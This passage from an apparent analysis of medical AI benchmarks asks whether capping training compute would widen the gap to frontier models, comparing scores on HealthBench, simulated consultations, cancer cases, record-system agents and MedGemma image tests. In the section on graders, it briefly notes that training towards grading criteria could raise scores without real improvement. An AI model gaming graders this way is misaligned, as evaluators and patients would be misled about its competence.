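| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | presumably above 10^25 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.476 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | presumably above 10^25 | 0.471 |
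| GLM-4.7 | probably 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.452 |
| gpt-oss-20b | under 10^24 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking | under 10^24 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.363 |

These win rates compare each model with the other eleven, so they average 0.5. They are not directly comparable with the win rates for the checkable tests, which are based on 71 configurations.

A 10^25 FLOP cap would remove the two leading models and leave Baichuan-M3 in first place, 0.071 behind GPT-5.2. Three models below that cap beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four beat Gemini 3 Pro. Under a 10^24 cap, the best remaining model would be gpt-oss-20b, 0.212 behind GPT-5.2. The gap under the lower cap might be somewhat smaller than this, because Warner and colleagues did not run the open-ended tests on Qwen3 Next, the best model under 10^24 on the half of the tests with checkable answers.

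Medical training does not make up for every other difference between models. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, and gpt-oss-120b, a general one, used similar amounts of training compute, but gpt-oss-120b's win rate is 0.075 higher. Baichuan-M3 is slightly ahead of gpt-oss-120b, but it used perhaps one and a half times as much compute.

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the tests with checkable answers but eighth on these free-response tests, and training compute explains neither result. A model can evidently answer exam questions correctly and still write replies that graders mark down.

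### Clinicians' questions in 2026

HealthBench Professional tests models on work that clinicians bring to a chatbot. OpenAI released it in April 2026 with ChatGPT for Clinicians, which is free for verified medical professionals in the United States (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). The tasks come from real conversations between clinicians and models, and at least three physicians checked each task, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

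Most scores in the next table come from Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, which collects published results. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, comes from LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*.

| Who answered | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
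| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |

The physicians had unlimited time and could search the web. They came much closer to the models than physicians did on the original HealthBench, where those working without AI averaged 13 out of 100.

At the launch, the five general models scored within 4.3 points of one another. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest general model in the comparison. If the product runs on GPT-5.4, what OpenAI built around the model raised the score by more than the gap between any two of the general models. A cap on training compute would still allow such additions.

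An open model released in October 2026 may rival frontier models on this test. Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, released the weights of Ling-3.1-flash that month (TechNode, *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model*, 2026). According to the model card, *Ling-3.1-flash*, from Ant's open-model team inclusionAI, the model performs strongly on several tests, including HealthBench Professional, and has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it.

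An aggregator lists second-hand scores of 65.3 percent for Ling-3.1-flash and 69.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. A gap of 3.9 points would be small, but changing the grader can move scores by more than that, as o3's drop of about nine points on the original HealthBench suggests. Ling therefore seems to be near the frontier, but these scores can't establish how near.

Ling-3.1-flash uses 25 billion parameters for each token. By the 6ND formula, its training would pass 10^24 FLOP after 6.7 trillion tokens and 10^25 after 67 trillion. Most recent open models of this kind were trained on 15 to 36 trillion tokens. If Ling was too, its training took roughly 2 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It almost certainly could have been trained under a 10^25 cap, but probably not under a 10^24 cap.

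Ant has since given the model medical training and released the result, inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash*, in November. Faisal (2026), in *Ant Group Open-Sources LingSante, a 560B Medical AI Model*, reports Ant's claim that this model ranks second only to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks of professional medical behaviour. The ranking is the developer's own, and a rank alone doesn't show how large the gap is.

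Ant also has a smaller medical model, inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante*, that might fit under the lower cap of 10^24 FLOP. It uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, the same as gpt-oss-120b, so its training would reach that cap only after about 33 trillion tokens.

### How answer length changes the score

Longer answers have more chances to earn points, as the warfarin example showed, and the effect could be large. LLM Reference lists a June 2026 score of 55.6 on the original HealthBench for one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whose replies averaged 1,764 characters, or about 300 words. The score is 11.6 points below GPT-5's from the year before, and even below gpt-oss-120b's.

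The drop is larger on HealthBench Hard, where LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1, while GPT-5 scored 46.2. OpenAI's models probably did not get worse at medicine, since GPT-5.6 Sol scores 14.3 points higher than GPT-5 on HealthBench Professional. Shorter answers are a likelier cause, though OpenAI may also have changed its grader or instructions.

LLM Reference ranks models by length-adjusted scores to reduce the reward for long replies. The adjustment raises the GPT-5.6 results only slightly, to 57.0 on the full test and 33.1 on Hard. Either the adjustment corrects for only part of length's effect, or something else changed as well.

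A raw HealthBench score is therefore a poor way to compare an open model with a frontier model from another year. Comparing gpt-oss-120b's 57.6 with GPT-5.6's 55.6 would make it look as if a 10^25 FLOP cap didn't reduce performance. OpenAI's August 2025 figures for gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 are better evidence because the company published them within days of each other, but they don't correct for answer length either. The real gap is larger than the reported 9.6 points if gpt-oss-120b writes longer answers than GPT-5, and smaller if it writes shorter ones.

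### Graders and training towards the criteria

Tests of this size have too many answers for physicians to read them all, so models do most of the grading. OpenAI checked its HealthBench grader against physicians' judgments of whether replies met the criteria. The grader's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for criteria that were met and criteria that weren't, was 0.709, compared with about 0.50 for random grading. Physicians also disagree with one another, and the grader did better than the average physician in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

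MedHELM, a set of medical tests from Stanford, gave a similar result. Ismail and colleagues cite its finding that a jury of models agreed with clinicians slightly more (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) than clinicians agreed with one another (0.43).

Random grading mistakes would make models look more alike than they are, because they take points from good answers and give points to bad ones. A grader biased toward a certain style would favour the models that write that way. OpenAI's models grade both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists GPT-5.4 as the grader for the physicians' score on HealthBench Professional. A bias toward OpenAI's style should have little effect on the gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, but it could put Baichuan's and Ant's models at a disadvantage.

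Warner and colleagues used two graders on nearly all the open-ended Medmarks tests to limit this problem. One was almost always GPT-5 mini, and the other was often Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's models took first, second and fourth place, but Gemini 3 Pro came eighth, so graders do not simply give higher scores to models from their own family. Warner and colleagues also noticed that some new graders have enough medical knowledge to correct a poor reference answer. This makes the grading more accurate, but it also means that a model's score can change when the grader does.

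Developers can also train models to meet the criteria. In reinforcement learning, a grading model can check each practice answer against a list of criteria and turn the points into a reward. Ismail and colleagues cite work by Gunjal and others (2025) in which this method improved HealthBench results substantially more than rewards based on a single overall rating. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that it uses HealthBench and HealthBench Professional to measure its progress on health answers.

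This kind of training needs little compute compared with pretraining, so developers under a cap could use it too. It narrows the gap if it teaches a model to give warnings that patients need, but it could also raise the score without narrowing the gap, by teaching the model to mention whatever graders tend to look for.

The HealthBench conversations and criteria have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been pretrained on them. The gpt-oss models could not have been, because their knowledge cutoff is June 2024. Ling-3.1-flash came out more than a year after the test, so its score on any of the conversations could partly reflect memorization.

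### What frontier models miss

Even frontier models are far from perfect on free-text answers, and their average scores can hide their worst replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical reasoning models, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third below the average. It also found that models were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

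In July 2026, Ismail and colleagues looked at which criteria the best models fail. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult cases with 184 criteria in total, and gave each criterion a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Human experts then judged the answers of three frontier models:

| Model | Weighted score (%) | Trivial criteria met (%) | Critical criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47 | 90.0 | 41.7 |
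| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 80.0 | 32.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 80.0 | 32.4 |

The models followed instructions and formatted their answers well, but they met fewer than half of the criteria for reasoning and safety. None of the three met 55 of the 108 critical criteria.

These percentages exaggerate how often frontier models fail in ordinary use because Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60 percent on it. A single case also accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that every model missed. Without that case, the models all missed the same 22 of the remaining 70 critical criteria, or 31 percent. There were only ten trivial criteria, too few for a precise comparison with the critical ones.

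Ismail and colleagues also had the three models grade the answers, and the models' grades matched the experts' on 92.8 to 94.6 percent of the judgments. The experts marked 62 percent of the criteria as not met, so marking every criterion as not met would have produced 62 percent agreement. The experts had also reconsidered their verdict whenever at least two of the models' grades differed from it, which may have raised the agreement.

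The models scored lowest on the case of a woman with severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, who was expecting twins. Labetalol is a standard drug for pre-eclampsia but can narrow the airways of people with asthma. The clinicians wanted the models to assess her asthma and weigh the two risks, but all three simply ruled the drug out.

In another case, a patient with a ruptured aorta needed a transfer to a hospital with a vascular surgeon. If the patient's heart stopped on the way, survival would be very unlikely, but the models' answers did not make clear that the crew should not attempt resuscitation. Criteria that reward completeness do little to train models to recognize when a doctor should withhold treatment.

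## How large is the gap when a model must gather information and work through a case in steps?

An exam question about a patient already contains the findings needed to answer it, but a doctor seeing the same patient has to obtain them. The doctor must decide what to ask and which tests to order, revise the diagnosis as results arrive, and judge when there is enough information to act. An early mistake can cause errors in every later step.

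When models must gather information and work through a case in steps, the best ones trained with less than 10^25 FLOP perform nearly as well as many frontier models. The few tested models that were clearly trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do much worse. Frontier models also fail often, and some kinds of failure appear in every model tested.

### Simulated consultations

For the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google tested models on 415 text-only cases from AgentClinic, a set of simulated consultations in which the model plays the doctor. GPT-4o played the patient and checked the diagnoses. AgentClinic's developers adapted 215 cases from MedQA questions and 200 from MIMIC-IV, a collection of real hospital records.

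| Who played the doctor | Training compute | MedQA cases (%) | MIMIC-IV cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 50.7 | 35.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 2.3 × 10^24 | 56.2 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 58.1 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | presumably above 10^25 | 58.3 | 48.4 |
| o3 | presumably above 10^25 | 65.8 | 50.6 |
| Physicians | – | 54.0 | – |

MedGemma 27B and DeepSeek-R1 each diagnosed about 51 percent of the 415 cases correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.5 percent, and o3 58.5 percent. The margin of error is about 5 points for each model, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead could be chance, while o3's is just large enough that it is probably real.

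The MedQA cases allow a rough comparison with the written exam. MedGemma 27B scored 87.7 percent on the exam and 56.2 percent in the consultations, while o3 fell from 93.3 to 65.8 percent. The gap between the two models grew from 5.6 to 9.6 points, but o3's relative advantage shrank, from 46 percent fewer errors than MedGemma on the exam to 22 percent fewer in the consultations. Some of the errors in the consultations may come from the simulation, since GPT-4o can give unhelpful answers as the patient or misjudge a diagnosis.

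Medical training helped more on these multi-step cases than on many other tests. MedGemma 27B beat its general counterpart by 5.5 points on the MedQA cases and by 10.8 points on the MIMIC-IV hospital cases, which Google had not used in developing the model. MedGemma still trails o3 by 4.6 points on the MIMIC-IV cases, less than half of that 10.8-point gain.

MedGemma's small lead over the physicians means little. The physicians' score comes from the original AgentClinic study, in which GPT-4 played the patient, and a different simulated patient could easily change the result by 2 points.

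Google also tested the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma on AgentClinic, but they had difficulty following its instructions, and Google left them out of the results table. MedGemma 4B scored 64.4 percent on the MedQA exam, so a model can reach that score and still struggle to conduct a consultation. Both 4B models were trained with about a tenth of the compute that a 10^24 FLOP cap would allow, so their difficulty doesn't show how well the best model under that cap could do.

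### Twenty blood-cancer cases

The OncoRounds test includes stronger models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare 32 models, 15 with open weights, on 20 difficult cases of blood cancer and related disease. A haematologist wrote the cases from scratch so that models could not have seen them in training, and other specialists reviewed them.

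Each case has three rounds. The patient first comes to an outpatient clinic, then enters hospital for scans and biopsies, and finally has genetic tests that determine the exact type of disease. In each round, the model requests one piece of information at a time until it chooses to stop. It then gives a diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses (the differential) and a treatment plan.

Five copies of GPT-5 Mini compare each answer with the specialists' reference and vote on whether it is correct (1 point), partially correct (0.5) or incorrect (0). A model that gets the diagnosis right in the first round and partially right in the other two earns 2 of 3 points for diagnosis, or 67 percent. The overall score averages the percentages for diagnosis, differential and treatment.

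The table's last column shows how often models that did not give a fully correct diagnosis in the first round gave a correct one by the third.

| Model | Training compute | Overall (%) | Diagnosis (%) | Early errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | presumably above 10^25 | 68.1 | 84.2 | 7 of 8 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | probably 10^24 to 10^25 | 66.3 | 72.5 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | presumably above 10^25 | 64.9 | 81.7 | 6 of 6 |
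| GPT-5.2, reasoning | presumably above 10^25 | 62.3 | 76.3 | 4 of 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 60.9 | 70.8 | 4 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | presumably above 10^25 | 58.8 | 69.2 | 2 of 7 |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 4 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 3 × 10^24 | 56.4 | 71.7 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | presumably above 10^25 | 54.8 | 61.4 | 0 of 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 3 × 10^23 | 50.0 | 64.2 | 1 of 11 |
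| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 45.6 | 50.8 | 2 of 16 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.7 × 10^23 | 40.9 | 48.3 | 1 of 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 6 × 10^24 | 40.2 | 56.7 | 3 of 15 |

Under a 10^25 FLOP cap, the best model would be MiniMax M2.1, which is only 1.8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 overall but 11.7 points behind it on diagnosis. Under a 10^24 cap, the best model that clearly qualifies is gpt-oss-20b, 18.1 points behind Opus 4.6 overall. MiniMax has not published how many tokens it trained M2.1 on, but if it used fewer than about 17 trillion, M2.1 would qualify under the lower cap too, and the overall gap there would shrink to 1.8 points.

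More compute helped less here than it did on exams. The larger gpt-oss model used about ten times the training compute of the smaller one and scored 6.4 points higher, and so lost 13 percent fewer points. On the Vals AI version of MedQA, the larger model made half as many errors as the smaller one. Newer methods made a bigger difference. Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were all trained with about 6 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but Kimi and GLM scored 18 to 21 points higher than Llama.

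Across the 15 models with known sizes, the correlation between total parameters and accuracy was 0.45. The evidence for this correlation is weak. Braitsch and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046, which corresponds to a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.09. Total parameters are also a poor proxy for training compute.

### Asking for information and correcting mistakes

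Accuracy correlated more closely with how much of the available information a model obtained (0.69 across all 32 models). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by failing to look for information, not by lacking medical knowledge. The correlation alone can't establish this, because medical knowledge also helps a model choose what to ask for. A direct test would be to give weaker models the complete case file and check whether they catch up.

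Stronger models were often better at correcting early mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its incomplete or wrong first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next corrected one of 14 and gpt-oss-20b one of 11. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the individual rates are imprecise, since six out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected none of its nine, despite its high training compute.

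Mistakes in reasoning followed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 checked the 17 models whose full written reasoning is available for errors such as ending the search after finding one plausible explanation. It found errors in 26.7 percent of Qwen3 Next's answers and 25 percent of gpt-oss-20b's, the two highest rates. The rate was 6.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 1.7 percent for both GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Size does not fully explain these differences, since Kimi K2 Thinking is much larger than gpt-oss-20b but still had a rate of 18.3 percent.

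All 32 models did worst on the differential diagnosis, averaging 43.6 percent, compared with 66.6 percent on the diagnosis itself. This may be partly because specialists disagree about which alternatives belong in the differential.

The models also stopped requesting information too soon. On average, they obtained 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available. Claude Opus 4.6 made 9.4 requests in the first round and 2.4 in the third, while gpt-oss-120b made 10.3 and 2.2.

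By the third round, the models had lost about half of their correct first-round diagnoses (156 of 307). This overstates how much the models got worse, because the reference answer becomes more demanding as the case proceeds. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, was enough in the first round. By the third, the model had to recognise that the disease had become acute myeloid leukaemia and state its genetic subtype, its risk category and that it had returned or resisted treatment. GLM-5 correctly changed its diagnosis to leukaemia but omitted several of these details and got half credit. Of the 29 models that were right at the start of this case, 26 lost full marks through similar omissions or worse mistakes. The missing details matter to patients because doctors choose treatment according to the subtype and risk.

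Good clinical reasoning did not ensure a correct result. The model gpt-oss-120b averaged 8.9 on a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning, where 6 counts as high quality, but its overall accuracy was only 56.4 percent. A doctor who judged the model by the quality of its explanations would trust it too much.

### What 20 cases can establish

Twenty cases are enough to detect large differences between models but not to rank models with similar scores. Within a round, the standard deviation of scores across model-case pairs was 18 to 20 points, which gives a model's average over 20 cases a margin of error of very roughly 5 to 8 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because all the models worked on the same cases. The 18-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-20b is therefore convincing, and the gap of nearly 12 points between Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b is probably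 real. The order of Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.1 could easily change with another set of cases.

Testing 32 models gives better evidence that a weakness is widespread among models, but it does not make the cases more representative. Three of the 20 cases account for 70 of the 156 diagnoses that went from correct to incomplete or wrong. All the cases are complicated, and many involve relapses or earlier transplants, so the scores are weak evidence of how models would perform on routine blood disorders or in other specialties. No doctors took the test, so it is unknown whether a specialist would score higher or lower than 68 percent.

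The grading adds some uncertainty too. GPT-5 Mini graded the answers, and its verdicts agreed well with a haematologist's. But it was also one of the 32 models tested, and it got the highest treatment score. A bias toward answers like its own could explain that score, but not the high scores of Anthropic's and MiniMax's models.

### Decisions that no model got right

A much larger study from August 2026, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested nine recent models on 2,005 single decisions about cancer care instead of whole cases. Of these, 1,586 came from the American NCCN treatment guidelines and 419 from published reports of patients with colorectal cancer. The models answered in one turn and could not collect further information, but they could say that they needed it. The study therefore tests whether models identify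 when they need more information, but not how they use it.

For 42.1 percent of the questions, none of the nine models gave the correct answer. The share was 35.7 percent for the guideline questions and 66.4 percent for the colorectal cases. The colorectal figure is hard to interpret because the official answer is the treatment the patient's doctors gave, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. A model could recommend the standard treatment and still be marked wrong.

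The next table gives the percentage of guideline questions each model answered correctly, and its results on three kinds of question. In the first, the guideline permits several treatments and the model must deal with the choice between them. In the second, the model must recognise that the patient belongs in another section of the guideline. In the third, it must select the right pathway before making any treatment decision.

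| Model | All guideline questions | Permitted treatments | Another section | Right pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2 | 49.7 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.5 | 47.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-5 | 32.2 | 45.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | 31.8 | 45.9 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 40.7 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
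| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0 | 32.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.8 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 10.0 |

Zhang and colleagues count four of the models as closed (Claude, GPT and the two Geminis) and five as open. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of models working in patient records, lists Qwen 3.6-Plus and MiniMax M2.7 as proprietary, so there may be only three open models. Either way, the overall scores show little sign of a gap between open and closed models. GLM-5, which a 10^25 FLOP cap would allow, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, but the difference could be due to chance.

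The hardest questions for all the models required sending the patient to the right section or pathway. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this correctly in 13 to 19 percent of cases, and GLM-5 in less than 2 percent. The overall scores barely reflect this difference because these questions make up only 246 of the 1,586 guideline questions. A cap that excluded the closed models would remove most of the limited ability models have shown on these tasks.

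The test also favours cautious models. By the researchers' count, a model should ask for more information before acting in 84 percent of the guideline questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted too early or without confirming that the treatment was suitable in about 21 percent of the questions, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the other seven models. All five models that the study counts as open did better on this measure of safety than those two, which are among the newest closed models. A test with more patients who needed immediate treatment would have penalised hesitation more heavily.

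A fixed program marked the answers partly by comparing their wording with the official answers, so it may have rejected some good answers that were worded differently. Two oncologists checked a sample and agreed with 93 percent of the program's marks. Two others reviewed the official answers to 80 questions that no model had solved, and both considered the official answer wrong for only two. Faulty marking therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 42 percent.

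Zhang and colleagues argue that larger models of the current kind will not overcome these failures, and Braitsch and colleagues make a similar argument about information-seeking. Neither study can show this, because neither varied training compute while keeping other things equal. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro overall, but it chose the right pathway in 10 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent for the older model. This suggests that a failure common to every model in 2026 may shrink in later ones.

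### Agents in simulated health records

Several tests place agents, models that act through software tools, in copies of hospital record systems filled with patient data. The agent has to look up entries, work out what the patient needs and record an order in the exact format the system accepts.

Frontier models complete nearly all of the simpler tasks. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that the best frontier model in a July 2026 comparison completed 93.7 percent of MedAgentBench, while the paper's own medical model, Cura 1T, completed 94.0 percent. Cura 1T's base model often identified the right action but submitted an order with a missing field or a wrong code, which the system rejected. Training on artificial examples of such orders helped raise the success rate from 84.7 to 97.3 percent in a version specialised for this test, though part of that rise may have come from a correction the developers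 made to the test set-up during the work. Cura 1T's name suggests about a trillion parameters, but parameter count alone isn't enough to determine whether its training compute was above or below the cap.

Models' scores differ more on harder tests. *PhysicianBench* gives agents up to 100 turns per task. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3 percent of the tasks on an average attempt and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7 percent, although Opus 4.6 had led OncoRounds. When GPT-5.5 attempted each task three times, it succeeded at least once on 57.4 percent of the tasks but all three times on only 28 percent. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), which adds medical images to the records, the best agent used Claude Opus 5.5 and completed 57.3 percent of the tasks. Predicting outcomes from records was among the easier tasks, while interpreting CT and MRI scans exactly and finding every error in a dataset were difficult.

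Long tasks can magnify small differences between models. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tests administrative work, and many of its tasks have 15 or more parts that must all be right. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each part right 98 percent of the time would finish 74 percent of 15-part tasks, while one that does so 95 percent of the time would finish only 46 percent. The test compared three closed models with two open ones that probably fall under a 10^25 FLOP cap, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B. The closed models led, with Claude Opus 4.6 completing the most whole tasks and GPT-5.4 getting the most individual parts right.

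That lead comes partly from the software around the models. Claude and GPT achieved their best results with their developers' own software for operating a computer, and agents using the researchers' standard software did substantially worse. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) measured the effect of such software by adding healthcare-specific support to eight agents in three simulated environments. The share of tasks completed within three attempts rose in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and environment. But GPT-5.4 fell from 26.7 to 10.5 percent on the administrative tasks, even though it got more of the individual parts right. A difference between two agents on these tests can therefore reflect the software around the model as much as its training compute.

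Medical training can also damage the skills an agent needs. Warner and colleagues gave models a calculator and a tool for running code on a set of medical calculations. Baichuan-M3, the strongest open model on their free-text tests, answered 77 questions correctly without the tools but incorrectly when it had them. It never used a tool on 96 percent of those questions. Warner and colleagues suspect that it lost the ability to use tools during medical training, since its base model could use them. Such a model might advise patients well but be unable to place an order in a hospital record system.

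## Where do small specialised models match or beat much larger ones?

Small medical models do best on images. In Google's 2025 tests, MedGemma 4B recognised findings on chest X-rays, tissue samples and retinal photographs better than much larger general models, although its training used about a tenth of the compute a 10^24 FLOP cap allows. By 2026, general models had caught up on chest X-rays, and they lead on skin conditions and on image questions that need medical reasoning. Small models match them on a few narrow text tasks, such as finding drug side effects in a report, but usually trail on questions about patient records.

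### How MedGemma reads an image

MedGemma combines an image encoder with a general language model. The encoder, a 400-million-parameter network called SigLIP, turns each image into 256 vectors (lists of numbers). The language model processes these vectors together with the question's tokens.

SigLIP learns from images paired with text. A companion network turns each text into a vector, and the training program compares every image with its own caption and with the captions of other images. For each comparison, it reduces this loss:

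loss = −ln σ(z × (t × s + b))

Here s is the similarity between the image and text vectors, z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, and t and b are numbers the program learns during training. As before, σ gives a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as true pairs become more similar and mismatched pairs less so, so the encoder learns to detect the visual details that distinguish one caption from another. Captions from the web distinguish cats from dogs, but they rarely distinguish moderate from severe retinal damage.

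Google therefore tuned the encoder on more than 33 million medical images with text, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report*. About 32.6 million were small patches cut from tissue slides. The other 635,000 included 231,483 chest X-rays with reports and 199,258 retinal photographs with labels. Medical images had a weight of 2 percent in the training mix, and the rest was SigLIP's original data, which protected the encoder's general abilities. Google then trained the language model further so that it could use the tuned encoder.

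Tuning the encoder took little compute. The encoder divides a full-resolution image into 4,096 patches, so by the 6ND formula one pass over the medical images takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Including the general images mixed in with them raises the total to about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2 percent of a 10^24 cap. A cap would therefore not stop another developer from repeating this work, but few could obtain 32 million tissue patches with descriptions, and Google's collection is private.

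Tests of the general Gemma 3 models suggest that labelled images matter more than total training compute for reading chest X-rays. Gemma 3 27B used far more training compute than the 4B version but scored lower on both of Google's unfamiliar test sets (26.2 against 32.6 on CheXpert, and 31.4 against 32.0 on CXR14). Medical training raised the 4B model's scores to 48.1 and 50.1. A 27B MedGemma that also reads images scored 49.9 and 45.3, no better overall than the 4B model. The two sizes share an encoder design, and a larger language model probably can't recover details the encoder doesn't pass on.

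### MedGemma against larger general models

The next table combines the 2025 results with those in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*. The X-ray scores are F1 averaged over several findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The other scores are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Test | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro |
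|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 48.1 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Chest X-rays, CXR14 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 39.2 | 32.0 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| Tissue samples | 69.8 | 70.0 | 42.7 | – | 59.3 | 59.1 |
| Diabetic damage to the retina | 64.9 | 76.8 | 27.7 | – | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Skin conditions | 71.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 | – | 79.5 | 84.0 |

In 2025, MedGemma 4B beat both frontier models on every test in the table except skin conditions. Its largest lead was 37 points on retinal photographs, where the model had to choose among five grades of disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly above the 20 percent expected from guessing on that test.

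MedGemma's largest leads also came on tissue, skin and retinal images that resembled its training images, although Google held the test images themselves out of training. The chest X-ray datasets CheXpert and CXR14 are better evidence because Google used neither in developing the model. MedGemma 4B still led o3 by 7 points on CheXpert and 18 on CXR14.

MedGemma 4B had an F1 of 32.8 on an unfamiliar set of colorectal tissue images. After Google fine-tuned it on images from that set, its F1 rose to 94.5, close to the 97.3 of a specialised tissue model. A hospital may therefore need to label some of its own slides before a small model works well there.

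The X-ray scores depend heavily on how the test images were labelled. MedGemma 4B scored 88.9 on one test set from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of hospital X-rays and reports that Google used in training, and 40.5 on another. Radiologists had checked the labels in the first set, and Google left out findings that were uncertain or not mentioned. The second set counted all such findings as absent. An F1 of 48 on CheXpert is therefore weak evidence of how often MedGemma would mislead a doctor, although models tested with the same labels can still be compared.

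Skin conditions are the exception, with Gemini 2.5 Pro leading MedGemma 4B by 9 points. General models were probably trained on many more photographs of skin than of retinas or stained tissue. The larger of two general models also did better, with Gemma 3 27B scoring 66.9 percent and Gemma 3 4B scoring 52.5 percent. The test is easier than a real diagnosis because Google drew the three wrong options at random from other skin conditions.

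By 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken MedGemma 1.5 on CheXpert and widened the general models' lead on skin images. MedGemma 1.5 still led Gemini 3 Pro by 11 points on tissue images and 13 on retinal images. Its 1.5-point lead on CXR14 is too small to mean much.

Part of Gemini's improvement at grading retinas may come from new prompts, since in 2026 Google told the models to choose a grade even if unsure. With that prompt, Qwen3 VL 4B, a small general model, scored 41.9 percent, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from the year before. Google built most of these models and ran all the tests. Its comparison stops at Gemini 3, and later frontier models may have closed more of the gap.

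Larger models do much better when a question requires reasoning about an image as well as recognising what is in it. On the image questions in MedXpertQA, the hard specialist exam, MedGemma 4B scored 24.4 percent and o3 scored 67.5 percent.

### Using the encoder alone

A developer who only needs to classify images doesn't need the language model, because Google released the tuned image encoder separately as MedSigLIP. To check for a collapsed lung, a program compares the X-ray's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "no pneumothorax" and "apical pneumothorax", and chooses the closest match.

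Google evaluated MedSigLIP using AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with a given finding above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. MedSigLIP averaged 0.844 over 13 chest X-ray findings, compared with 0.824 for Google's earlier encoder made only for chest X-rays. On tissue images, a specialised encoder scored slightly higher than MedSigLIP, at 0.897 compared with 0.878.

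Training a simple statistical classifier on MedSigLIP's vectors raised the AUC for grading diabetic eye disease from 0.759 to 0.857. An encoder of this size would have to train on about 100 billion full-resolution images to reach 10^24 FLOP, so neither cap would affect such tools.

### The X-ray report study

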